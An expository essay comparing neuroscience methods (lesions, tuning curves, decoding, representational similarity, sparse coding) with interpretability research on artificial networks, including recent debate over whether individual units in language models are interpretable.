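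For the tuning study, Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a "spike" and compared a transistor's spike rate with the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel. A few transistors had strong tuning curves, some with a single peak at a preferred brightness. But they knew from the chip's design that none of the five transistors they show is directly related to the pixel's brightness. The tuning probably came from differences between stages of the game, which changed both the picture and the transistors' activity.

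Jonas and Kording list many differences between brains and processors. Neurons are analogue and slow, work in parallel on a huge scale, and have far more inputs than a transistor. They accept that people should be sceptical about generalising from a processor to a brain. But they see little reason to assume that the same methods would be more meaningful on a brain, and ask how methods that fail on a simple processor could work on a brain.

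That is a reasonable demand, but lesioning a processor differs from lesioning a brain or a trained network. The games are stored in memory outside the processor, which runs whatever program it reads, so no part of it could have been just for Donkey Kong. Brains and trained networks store what they learn in their connections, so they could have a part that serves a single skill. The chip lesions show that a selective effect doesn't prove specialisation, but they can't show how common specialisation is in systems that learn.

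Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposed testing the methods on trained networks, which share more of the brain's basic properties. The networks needn't work as brains do, because a useful tool should reveal something about two species of animal even if they solve a task differently. The same goes for a network, provided that its data meet the tool's assumptions. Most networks have no natural oscillations, for example, so they are a poor test of methods for analysing brain rhythms.

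Lindsay would grade each attempt. From lowest to highest, the grades are for a result that nobody can interpret, one that offers some intuition but suggests no experiment, one that suggests an experiment, and one whose predictions the experiment confirms. Researchers would choose the tools and networks in advance and report the failures too. Lindsay counts it as an advantage that nobody knows beforehand how a trained network works, because people who know the answer may wrongly believe the method led them to it. The disadvantage is that a confirmed prediction doesn't show how much of the mechanism the method missed.

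### Cells and units for one concept

The most famous question about tuning is whether the brain has "grandmother cells". Lettvin made up the term in a humorous story in 1969, for a cell that responds only to one's grandmother. The psychologist Jerzy Konorski had seriously proposed something similar two years earlier. The rival idea is a population code, in which each cell responds to many things and only the pattern across many cells identifies a person.

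In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported recordings from eight people with severe epilepsy. Surgeons had implanted electrodes in and around the hippocampus to find out where the seizures began. The team showed the patients about 90 pictures in a typical session. One cell fired in response to seven different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston but hardly responded to pictures of other people, animals or buildings. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, to a drawing of her and to her written name. Neuroscientists now call such neurons concept cells.

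Simple arithmetic suggests that these are not grandmother cells. Suppose that the region has a billion cells and only one stands for each person. The team recorded from about 1,000 cells or small groups of cells. Testing 1,000 cells with 90 pictures gives 90,000 chances of a match, each with odds of one in a billion, so the probability of finding even one such cell is about 1 in 11,000. The team found dozens, so each concept must activate a great many cells, and each cell probably responds to other things that the team did not show. In a later session, the Aniston cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, who appeared in the same television series.

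In 2021 Gabriel Goh, Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI compared these cells with units in CLIP, a network that learns to match images with captions. One unit responded to photographs of spiders, drawings of the comic-book hero Spider-Man, and images of the word "spider". This suggested that written words could make the network misidentify objects. When the team put a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. This result strengthens their account of the tuning because it confirmed a prediction about the network's behaviour.

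The similarity is a case of convergence, which CLIP's training helps to explain. CLIP learns to give an image and a matching caption similar vectors, so it benefits from units that respond to a concept whether it appears as a picture or a word. The human cells are in a region important for memory, and they respond about a third of a second after the picture appears, later than the visual cortex. They may therefore have more to do with remembering Aniston than with recognising her, whereas CLIP's units help to classify the image.

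### Cells and units that respond to several things

Many cells respond to combinations of features, a property neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. In 2013 Mattia Rigotti and colleagues found many such cells in recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember two objects and the order in which they saw them. A cell might respond, for example, to a certain object in a certain position during one type of memory test. As *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* notes, the population still carried information about the task after the team excluded cells that were individually selective for the task.

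Mixed selectivity can simplify what a downstream cell has to compute. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, and suppose a cell should fire when exactly one of them is 1. It can't do this with a threshold on a weighted sum of A and B, because if each input is enough by itself, the two together are more than enough. Now add a mixed cell C that fires only when A and B are both 1. The sum A + B − 2C is 1 when exactly one of A and B is 1, and 0 otherwise. When the monkeys made mistakes, much of the variety that mixed selectivity adds to their cells' responses was missing.

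Interpretability researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several things that seem unrelated. Anthropic (2023) describes a unit in the image network InceptionV1 that responded to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a unit in another image network, ResNet50, that responded to lipstick and wild boars. The monkeys' cells combined variables from the same task, so the usefulness of those cells doesn't explain why a unit would respond to both lipstick and boars.

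One possible explanation is that the network's features do not correspond to individual units. Suppose a layer has two units and represents two features by the activations (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both units respond to both features, even though the layer has enough units for each feature to have its own. The sum of the two activations depends only on the first feature, and the difference only on the second. As the grammatical-number paper points out, functions that act on each unit separately discourage such arrangements but don't eliminate them.

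Superposition is a different explanation, in which the network has more features than units. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives misaligned features as one of three ways in which units can be polysemantic without it. The simplest example of superposition has three features and two units. Let the features point in directions 120° apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A later layer can estimate how strongly each feature is present by multiplying the activations $a$ by that feature's direction $f_k$ and setting negative results to zero:

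$$r_k = \max(0,\; a \cdot f_k)$$

| Features present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Estimates for features 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Unit 1 responds to all three features and unit 2 to two of them, so recording either unit alone would give a confusing picture. The estimates are perfect when one feature is present, too weak when two are, and useless when all three are. Superposition therefore suits features that rarely occur together. A network with more units can represent many more features than it has units, using almost perpendicular directions that interfere only slightly. In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic trained tiny networks to reconstruct more features than they had hidden units. When the features were rare enough,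 the networks learned arrangements like the one above, including triangles and pentagons.

If large models do the same, studying them one unit at a time is the wrong approach. Anthropic concluded in 2023 that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, which try to separate the overlapping features.

### The return to single units in 2026

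Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped establish this view but abandoned it in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the original evidence. The first published example of superposition was a car feature in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread into a set of dog units. For the theory to hold, later units would have to recover the car feature from that combination, but Cammarata reports that none do. Cammarata also retrained the network with newer architectural features, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of units in the last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99 to 100%.

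Cammarata reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Each unit's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate "pole". In these audits, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood. In 2023 an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of units in a language model interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

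The 90% figure depends heavily on how many weak activations one includes and what one counts as a single job. Cammarata describes a unit that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata counts this as one job that grew offshoots, but a stricter judge could count two. Cammarata also presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports firmer tests. The team had AI agents write a short description of what each unit does, then checked whether the description predicted the unit's behaviour. Given a description, a second model could distinguish text that activated the unit from random text with 95% accuracy, though this is a fairly easy comparison. In a harder test, the team replaced a unit's strong activations with ones predicted from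 its description, which undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the unit. The team also used the descriptions to write text that activated units more strongly than any text in a sample of 10 billion tokens. These results would earn Lindsay's top grade, although Tigges and colleagues accept that some units are genuinely polysemantic.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, looked at what a unit adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. They found that a unit adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One unit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates on text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on text about the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs look unrelated, but the unit adds "John" in both cases. An automatic description of what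 activates the unit doesn't mention John.

In 1988, the neuroscientists Sidney Lehky and Terrence Sejnowski drew a similar lesson from an artificial network they had trained to compute the curvature of surfaces from their shading. Some of its hidden units had receptive fields like those of cells that physiologists took for bar or edge detectors, but the network used them to compute curvature. They argued that a cell's function depends on both its receptive field and where its output goes, which they called its projective field.

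Other evidence supports working with single units. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that a description in terms of units can be as sparse as one from sparse autoencoders, and that about 100 units control whether a model makes a verb agree with its subject. Shone and Dunlap report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that units chosen by an AI agent or a simple similarity search usually detect harmful text worse than trained classifiers, but steer a model about as well as trained methods.

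*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* provides evidence on the other side. It compares AlexNet's units with its principal components, the directions in which its activations vary most, and finds that the components explain the network more completely and more clearly. This may be weak evidence about newer designs, given what Cammarata found on retraining InceptionV1. The number of units involved is a more relevant challenge. When Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the parts of a model that they tested, its prediction error rose by just 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many units 23 open models needed to keep the rise in error to that same level. Between the smallest and largest versions of Google's Gemma 3, the share of units needed for each token fell from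 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every unit has one clear function, nobody can follow that many at once. The post does not test the 90% figure.

Clean units wouldn't rule out superposition elsewhere in a model either. Each layer of Qwen3-32B has 25,600 feed-forward units but passes its results on in a vector of only 5,120 numbers. If most of those units mean different things, the directions in which they write to that vector have to overlap. The new findings undermine the claim, based on older networks and weaker tools, that units are hopeless to study one at a time. But Shone and Dunlap also found that researchers usually have to change many units to make a model get a fact wrong, so a single readable unit is seldom the whole explanation.

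### Selective units and important units

A unit that responds to cats may not matter much for recognising cats. In 2018 Ari Morcos, Botvinick and colleagues at DeepMind tested this in image classifiers, using an index of selectivity that they adapted from neuroscience:

$$s = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for the class that excites it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for everything else scores 0.8, and a unit that responds equally to every class scores 0. The team then removed units one at a time and found that a unit's selectivity poorly predicted how much accuracy the network lost.

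Later that year Bolei Zhou and colleagues confirmed this for overall accuracy, but found that a unit's selectivity did help to predict how much disabling it would reduce accuracy on individual classes. If a network sorts pictures into 1,000 equally common classes, misclassifying every picture in one class lowers overall accuracy by no more than 0.1 percentage points. Measuring only overall accuracy could therefore easily miss a specialised unit. As with the three video games, how important a part seems depends on which behaviour researchers measure.

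In 2020 Matthew Leavitt and Morcos ran an experiment that nobody can do on an animal, training networks with a penalty for selectivity. The penalty cut selectivity in one network by a factor of 2.5 without affecting accuracy, and in another it raised accuracy by more than two percentage points. Lindsay cites work like this as evidence that neuroscientists have overrated tuning, partly because for a long time they could record only one cell at a time.

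The evidence for specialised units is stronger in language models. In *Truth Neurons*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for units that pushed a model towards the true answer when it had to choose between a true and a false one. Switching off 37 such units in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lowered its accuracy on the TruthfulQA benchmark from 62% to 43%, while switching off 37 random units made no difference. The size of the effect varied between models. In OLMo-2-7B, switching off 655 units lowered accuracy by only about one point.

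The control with random units shows that the 37 units are unusual, but not that they represent truth. Removing units that are important for following instructions or handling the answer labels could also lower accuracy. Li and colleagues found that removing too many units made the model worse at following instructions. Accuracy of 43% is also below the 50% expected from guessing, so the model may have begun to prefer false answers or sometimes failed to give a valid one. A better control would remove equally influential units that seem unrelated to truth.

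### When the rest of the system reacts

Removing a part can also change how the remaining parts behave. Otchy, Ölveczky and colleagues found this effect in zebra finches. An area called Nif sends signals to HVC, a region that controls song. Suddenly silencing Nif disturbed HVC's activity, and the song broke down. After permanent damage to Nif, both HVC's activity and the song recovered within days.

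When part of a language model is removed, other parts can compensate, making the removed part look less important than it is. In 2024 Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda removed individual attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer, from several models. Later components often made up for some of the loss, though the amount varied between texts, and these components occasionally overcorrected.

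One cause is the final normalization layer. Suppose a model's score for the right word is 6 before normalization, a head supplies 2 of it, and the layer divides by 2, giving 3. Removing the head lowers the score to 4, which would become 2 if the layer still divided by 2. But removing the head also shrinks the vector being normalized, so the layer may now divide by 1.8, which gives about 2.2 and hides about a fifth of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda found that this could reverse up to 30% of the drop in score. Unlike the finches' recovery, it happens immediately and doesn't change the network's connections.

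Sometimes the compensation is almost complete. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, finishes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They identified heads that copy "Mary" to the output. Removing them all reduced the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" by only about 5%, because other heads took over the copying. A simple ablation test would have suggested that the original heads hardly mattered.

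### Causal relevance and causal role

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, by Zhimin Hu and colleagues, separates two conclusions that researchers often confuse in ablation studies. A part is causally relevant if changing it changes the behaviour. Its causal role is the operation it performs, and several possible roles may fit the same change in behaviour. The 37 "truth" units are relevant to choosing answers on TruthfulQA, but they could be detecting falsehoods, recalling facts or linking an answer to its label. To choose between these roles, researchers should state the proposed operation in advance, then predict which later activations an intervention will and won't change, and at what point the changes will occur.

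Hu and colleagues cite a 2016 mouse study by Nuo Li and colleagues as an example of a good experiment. While a mouse waits to make a planned movement, cells in both halves of its motor cortex show preparatory activity. Briefly silencing one half disturbed its activity, which soon recovered. When the team silenced both halves, the activity did not recover before the waiting period ended. This suggests that either half can keep the plan and help to restore the other, which silencing one half alone could not have shown. The same design would suit the copying heads in GPT-2 small. Removing both the original heads and their backups would show how much the model relies on them together.

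The neuroscience commentary *Quantifying the role of neurons for behavior is a mediation question* (2019) warns that "tuning curves by themselves can never produce an understanding". A mediation question concerns how much of an input's effect on behaviour passes through a particular part. In a network, researchers can measure this with activation patching, which means running the model on one input with some activations set to their values from another. Suppose that changing "France" to "Italy" in a question raises the score for "Rome" by 10 points. If keeping "France" but giving one unit its "Italy" value raises the score by 2, that unit alone can carry 2 of the 10 points. The result can depend on the replacement input and the way the answer is scored, so it isn't a fixed property of the unit.

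### Learned or rediscovered

Some of these lessons came to interpretability directly from neuroscience. Morcos, who trained as a neurobiologist, tested neuroscientists' assumption about selectivity with the kind of index they use themselves. Li and colleagues chose their candidate "truth" units on one half of the questions and ran their statistical tests on the other half. They credit this precaution to Edward Vul and colleagues, who in 2009 criticised brain-imaging studies for using the same data to select the most promising parts of the brain and to measure their effects.

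Other lessons came from work on artificial neural networks. Arora and colleagues trace the idea that concepts may not match single units to a 1986 work by Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist in the parallel distributed processing group, which used such networks to model the mind. His work came decades before Rigotti's study. Lehky and Sejnowski's warning about outputs also came from a network. The warning then entered neuroscience, and researchers who study artificial networks are now relearning it.

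Interpretability researchers seem to have discovered compensation independently of neuroscience, since Wang and colleagues found the backup heads while analyzing a language model. Hu and colleagues compared Rushing and Nanda's results with the finch study only later, in 2026. The causes are unrelated, because the finch's brain gradually readjusted its activity while the language model rescaled a vector and used heads it already had. After removing a part from either, researchers should record what changes downstream before deciding what the part did.

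## Decoding, comparing and decomposing whole populations

Recordings of single cells or units can miss anything that appears only in the combined activity of many. Neuroscientists study whole populations in three main ways, and interpretability researchers now use versions of each. They train a program to read a variable from the activity, measure how similar two populations are, or break the activity down into simpler parts.

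### Brain decoders and linear probes

Brain-imaging studies traditionally compared a region's average activity in two conditions, while multi-voxel pattern analysis compares the pattern of activity across voxels. Suppose two voxels respond with 3 and 1 when someone sees a face, and with 1 and 3 when they see a house. The average is 2 both times, so comparing averages shows no difference. But subtracting the second voxel's response from the first's gives 2 for the face and −2 for the house. In 2005, Yukiyasu Kamitani and Frank Tong used patterns like this in the visual cortex to determine the tilt of stripes on a screen.

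A linear probe does the same with a network's activations. It computes

$$p = \text{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

where $h$ is the list of activations in one layer and $p$ gives a probability for each possible answer. Training adjusts only $W$ and $b$ and leaves the network itself alone. If $h$ held voxel responses, this would be a brain decoder.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached probes to ResNet-50, an image classifier with residual connections, and trained them to name the object in a picture. A probe on the raw pixels was wrong 99% of the time. The error was 94% after the first block and 31% after the last, even though a later layer can't contain more information about a picture than the pixels do. Alain and Bengio explain this by comparing a photograph of a lion with a printout of the file's raw bytes. The printout holds at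 least as much information, but a person can quickly recognize the lion only in the photograph. A linear probe therefore measures how easy a variable is to read from a layer, not just whether the information is there.

Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, write that probing "originated in neuroscience" and that several groups introduced it to artificial networks in 2016. Neuroscience did come first, but the groups' own papers give different accounts of where the idea came from. Ettinger, Elgohary and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Composition in Sentence Vector Representations*, say that multivariate pattern analysis inspired their approach, which they had first proposed in 2016. They also took their emphasis on experimental controls from cognitive neuroscience and the psychology of language. Alain and Bengio started from information theory, compared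 their probes to thermometers, and cited no brain imaging. Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, cited none either. So one group borrowed probing directly from neuroscience, and the other two apparently invented it independently.

Independent invention is plausible because the classifiers did not come from neuroscience. According to Hebart and Baker (2017), brain decoding grew partly out of the use of such methods for practical prediction. Many of today's interpretability researchers got probes from language processing rather than brain imaging. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) describe how language-processing researchers complained that newcomers were "rediscovering" their methods.

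Representation engineering, a later method, borrows more explicitly from neuroscience. Andy Zou and colleagues proposed it in 2023 as a way to find directions in a model's activations for concepts such as honesty and then use them for steering. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) trace its inspiration to a school of neuroscience that explains thought by the activity of whole populations of neurons instead of the wiring between cells. Zou's team named their reading procedure "linear artificial tomography", after brain scanning, and modelled its steps on an imaging study. They design stimuli and a task, record the activity, and fit a linear model. The point of view and the experimental plan came from neuroscience, while the mathematics is ordinary statistics.

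### Decodable but unused

Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019) say that neuroscientists interpret activity patterns as having the function of conveying information about the world. A good decoding score can't establish that function, because the information may be a by-product. Adi and colleagues found a simple example when they represented each sentence by the average of its word vectors, a method not designed to record sentence length. A probe could still sort the sentences into eight length ranges with 45 to 65% accuracy, compared with 20% for always guessing the most common range. Vectors that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged, so longer sentences tend to have smaller averages.

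Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018), in *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*, looked for information in the human brain that people don't use in their behaviour. They decoded the category of objects from brain scans and tested whether the same decoder could predict how people categorised the objects. They could decode category throughout the brain's visual areas, but only some of the decodable activity patterns predicted behaviour. The link with behaviour was strongest towards the front of the ventral temporal cortex, on the underside of the brain.

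In *Decoding the Brain* (2019), Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein describe a 2007 study by Mark Williams and colleagues, who scanned people as they judged shapes. If the brain used a pattern of activity for the task, shape should have been easier to decode from that pattern when people answered correctly than when they made mistakes. Williams's team could decode shape from both early visual areas and a region that responds to objects, but they reported this difference only in the object region. Ritchie and colleagues still regard a correlation with behaviour as fairly weak evidence that the brain uses a pattern, since the pattern can predict an answer without causing it.

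In a 2021 study, Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data designed so that a property such as the verb's tense was no help. Probes could still read the unused property from the networks' activations. The networks had probably kept it because it was already in the word vectors they started from, and nothing in training forced them to discard it.

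Yanai Elazar and colleagues asked the causal question directly in BERT, also in 2021. They trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, then removed the direction $w$ that the probe relied on:

$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

Here $w$ has length 1. If $h$ is (3, 4) and $w$ is (1, 0), then $h'$ is (0, 4), so the first number becomes 0. The team repeated this with new probes until no linear probe could find the property, then measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. A probe's accuracy on a property was a poor predictor of how much removing that property hurt BERT's performance.

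Removal doesn't show where a model uses the information, though. Ivanova and colleagues point out that erasing part-of-speech information from an early layer will harm a model even if the model only processes it several layers later.

### Controls for decoding

Neuroscientists call one misuse of a decoder "decoding from the retina". A powerful enough decoder could identify objects from the activity of cells in the eye, but the eye doesn't recognise objects, so the decoder would be recognising them itself. Many neuroscientists therefore allow only linear decoders, as a rough model of what the next group of cells could read. Ivanova and colleagues accept this as a reasonable approximation but warn that it can be wrong in both neuroscience and deep learning. Nerve cells' dendrites and most network layers compute nonlinearly, so the next stage may be able to use information that a linear probe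 can't find.

In 2019 the language researchers John Hewitt, one of Ivanova's co-authors, and Percy Liang developed a different control. They gave each word an arbitrary label, such as 7 for every "cat", and trained a probe to predict it. The network never learned these labels, so the probe can only succeed by memorising them. Suppose a probe scores 97% on parts of speech. That is weak evidence that the network represents them if the probe also scores 93% on arbitrary labels, and stronger evidence if it scores only 60%.

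A probe can also succeed by using patterns in the test sentences, even when the representation lacks the information being tested. Adi and colleagues' probe could tell which of two words came first in a sentence with 70% accuracy, using averaged word vectors that ignore word order. When they removed the average and gave the probe just the two words, accuracy fell by only about 3 percentage points. The probe could still do well because some words tend to come before others in English. When the team shuffled the words in every sentence, accuracy fell to chance.

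Ettinger and colleagues turned this into a routine check. They used software to generate sentences such as "the professor helped the student" and "the student was helped by the professor", and trained a probe to identify who had helped whom. An average of word vectors can't encode the answer, so if a probe succeeded using averages, the team knew that the sentences contained other clues to the answer and changed the sentences. They also tested the probe on pairs of nouns and verbs absent from its training data.

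Ivanova and colleagues recommend another practice from brain imaging: reversing the analysis to predict the activity from the variable. Suppose probes can decode both a word's sound and its grammatical role perfectly from a layer, but sound explains 60% of the variation in the layer's activations and grammatical role explains 5%. Decoding alone would make the two look equally important, but the reversed analysis suggests that the layer mostly represents sound. The comparison has to account for the number of variables in each set, since a larger set will usually explain more.

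### Comparing populations

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) needs only a set of stimuli, whereas a decoder also needs a variable chosen in advance. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, Marieke Mur and Peter Bandettini introduced RSA in 2008 to compare systems whose parts can't be paired up, as with a monkey's cells, a person's voxels and a model's units. For each system, researchers measure the distance between its responses to each pair of stimuli. They then correlate one system's list of distances with another's.

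Suppose system A has two units, which respond to a cat with (0, 0), a dog with (0, 3) and a car with (4, 0). System B has three cells, which respond with (1, 1, 1), (1, 7, 1) and (1, 1, 9). System C has a single unit, which responds with 2, 5 and 1.

| Pair | Distance in A | Distance in B | Distance in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Cat and car | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| Dog and car | 5 | 10 | 4 |

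The distances in A and B have a correlation of 1, although the systems have different numbers of parts and different responses. The distances in A and C have a correlation of only 0.33. Real studies use many more stimuli. In 2008 Kriegeskorte and colleagues used 92 pictures, which give 4,186 pairs, to compare the inferior temporal cortex of people and monkeys. They found that both species' responses separated animate from inanimate things.

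RSA became a standard method through neuroscience, but the idea behind it is older. In 1970 the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman asked people to judge how similar the shapes of US states were, first from memory and then from drawings. The two sets of judgements agreed, which suggested that mental images preserve the relations between shapes. In 2000 Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell compared artificial networks by correlating distances between their activations, eight years before RSA was named.

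Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Simon Kornblith and colleagues at Google proposed in 2019, is a close relative. Researchers first subtract each unit's average from its activations. They then fill a table $K$ with the dot products between one system's responses to every pair of stimuli, and a table $L$ with those of the other system. The score is

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}$$

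Kornblith's team cite Kriegeskorte's similarity tables, but the formula they use to compare networks comes from statistics and machine learning. It worked well at matching corresponding layers in networks trained from different random starting points. Engineers had already compared networks with older statistical tools. Alain and Bengio describe one such study from 2017, in which early layers settled into their final form much sooner than later ones.

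In the example, CKA and RSA both give A and B a score of 1, but CKA gives A and C a score of 0.80, while RSA gives them 0.33. This is partly because dot products grow with the square of distance, so the longest distances count most, and the dog and the car are furthest apart in both systems. Interpreting a similarity score therefore requires knowing which formula produced it.

A perfect score on RSA or CKA doesn't show that two systems compute in the same way. One network might add two digits by doing arithmetic, while another has memorised all 100 sums. If their final layers represent the answers identically, both measures give 1 when comparing those layers. Comparing earlier layers as well might reveal the difference.

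Stimuli can create false matches too. In 2022 Marin Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues added one pixel to each training picture. The pixel's position indicated the category, and similar categories had nearby positions. A network that relied on the pixel still matched recordings from monkeys' inferior temporal cortex about as well as one trained on normal pictures did. In the same year MohammadReza Davari and colleagues showed that CKA can also produce false mismatches. Moving the activations for a small group of images could greatly lower the score while leaving the classes just as easy to separate.

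Failing to find something also doesn't prove that it is absent. *Differential weighting of information during aloud and silent reading*, an RSA study of people reading words in a scanner, reports clear traces of the words' appearance, spelling and sound, but none of their meaning, whether people read aloud or silently. The readers' brains presumably represented some meaning in a form that the scanner or the comparison missed.

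### Sparse coding

Decomposition is probably where interpretability owes most to neuroscience. The algorithm with which Olshausen and Field obtained edge detectors from photographs in 1996 is called sparse coding. It minimises

$$\lVert x - \Phi a \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |a_i|$$

where $x$ is a patch of an image, the columns of $\Phi$ are a dictionary of patterns, and $a$ lists how much of each pattern to use. The first term is the error in rebuilding the patch. The second term charges for every pattern used, and $\lambda$ sets the price.

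For example, let $x$ be (1, 1), and let the dictionary contain (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). Adding the first two patterns rebuilds $x$ exactly, with amounts that total 2. Using only the third rebuilds it almost exactly, with an amount of 1.41, so the algorithm selects the third because its total is lower. Training adjusts the dictionary as well as the amounts, so the dictionary ends up with the patterns that most reduce these totals over many patches.

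Olshausen and Field wanted to explain why the primary visual cortex has the receptive fields it does, and they built on an older theory that the senses represent the world with few active cells. They learned a dictionary of 192 patterns from 16-by-16-pixel patches of natural scenes. Most of the patterns were short edges, each with its own position, angle and width. Principal component analysis, which has no penalty on activity, instead gave patterns that spread over the whole patch. Signal-processing engineers had also described signals with a few items from a dictionary, but they usually designed the dictionary by hand.

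Dictionary learning then spread through signal processing and machine learning, and researchers gradually applied it to language. In the mid-2010s, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues applied sparse coding to word vectors. They found that the vector for "tie" was roughly a sum of separate vectors for clothing, sport, wiring and music. In 2021 Olshausen himself, with Zeyu Yun, Yubei Chen and LeCun, used dictionary learning to analyse a transformer's activations.

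The sparse autoencoders that became popular in 2023 use a small network to do the same job:

$$f = \max(0,\; W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

$$\text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

| | Sparse coding, 1996 | Sparse autoencoder, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Input $x$ | Patch of a photograph | Activations of a language model |
| Dictionary | $\Phi$ | $W_d$ |
| How the amounts are found | A new search for each patch | One pass through a trained encoder |
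| Allowed amounts | Positive or negative | Zero or positive |
| Size of the dictionary | 192 patterns for 256 pixels | Usually many more items than activations |

The two losses are nearly identical. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, whose 2023 study was one of the first of its kind on language models, cite a 1997 follow-up by Olshausen and Field as a source of the technique. This counts as direct borrowing, although the technique reached interpretability through engineering and the encoder came from research on artificial networks.

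But the reason for expecting sparseness has changed. Olshausen and Field relied on the fact that a few edges account for most of a patch of a photograph. Users of sparse autoencoders relied on the hypothesis that networks use superposition, which works best when features are rare. The equation's success on photographs doesn't show that this hypothesis is true.

### Features in large models

In October 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic broke down the activity of 512 units in a one-layer language model into more than 4,000 features. Many were easier to understand than the units. One responded to Arabic script and another to DNA sequences. In May 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs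 of it, even though the team had trained the dictionary only on text. When the team fixed this feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. The following month Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI reported a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4.

These dictionaries left out a lot of the model's activity. Researchers can test this by replacing a layer's activations with the rebuilt version and running the rest of the model. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that this usually made a model as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. OpenAI's figure for GPT-4 was about a tenth. Newer designs have improved on these results, but some of the missing activity may matter for the behaviour a researcher wants to explain.

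A more basic problem is that the features are not unique. Suppose that in the earlier example (1, 0) means "red" and (0, 1) means "square". A model may represent the two properties separately, but if red squares are common, a dictionary can add an item for "red square" and describe each one with one item instead of two. In 2025 Patrick Leask and colleagues found signs of this in real dictionaries. They trained a second dictionary on the items of the first, and it split an item for "Einstein" into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Larger dictionaries also contained items that smaller ones had missed. The features a researcher finds therefore depend on the dictionary's size, so nobody can call any one set the model's true parts.

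Features also change between training runs. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained dictionaries of 131,000 items on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting point, and found that the runs shared about 30% of their features. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* cites a partly reassuring 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues, in which the subspaces occupied by groups of features were reproducible even when the features were not. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) cover the same plane as (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), so two dictionaries can cover the same plane without sharing any of the items in it.

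Thomas Heap and colleagues ran a control like the untrained networks used in vision research. They trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, and automatic tests rated many of the resulting features as interpretable, with scores similar to those for trained transformers. Text has its own structure, which a sparse autoencoder can pick up even through a network that has learned nothing. An interpretable feature is therefore not enough to show that the network learned a concept during training.

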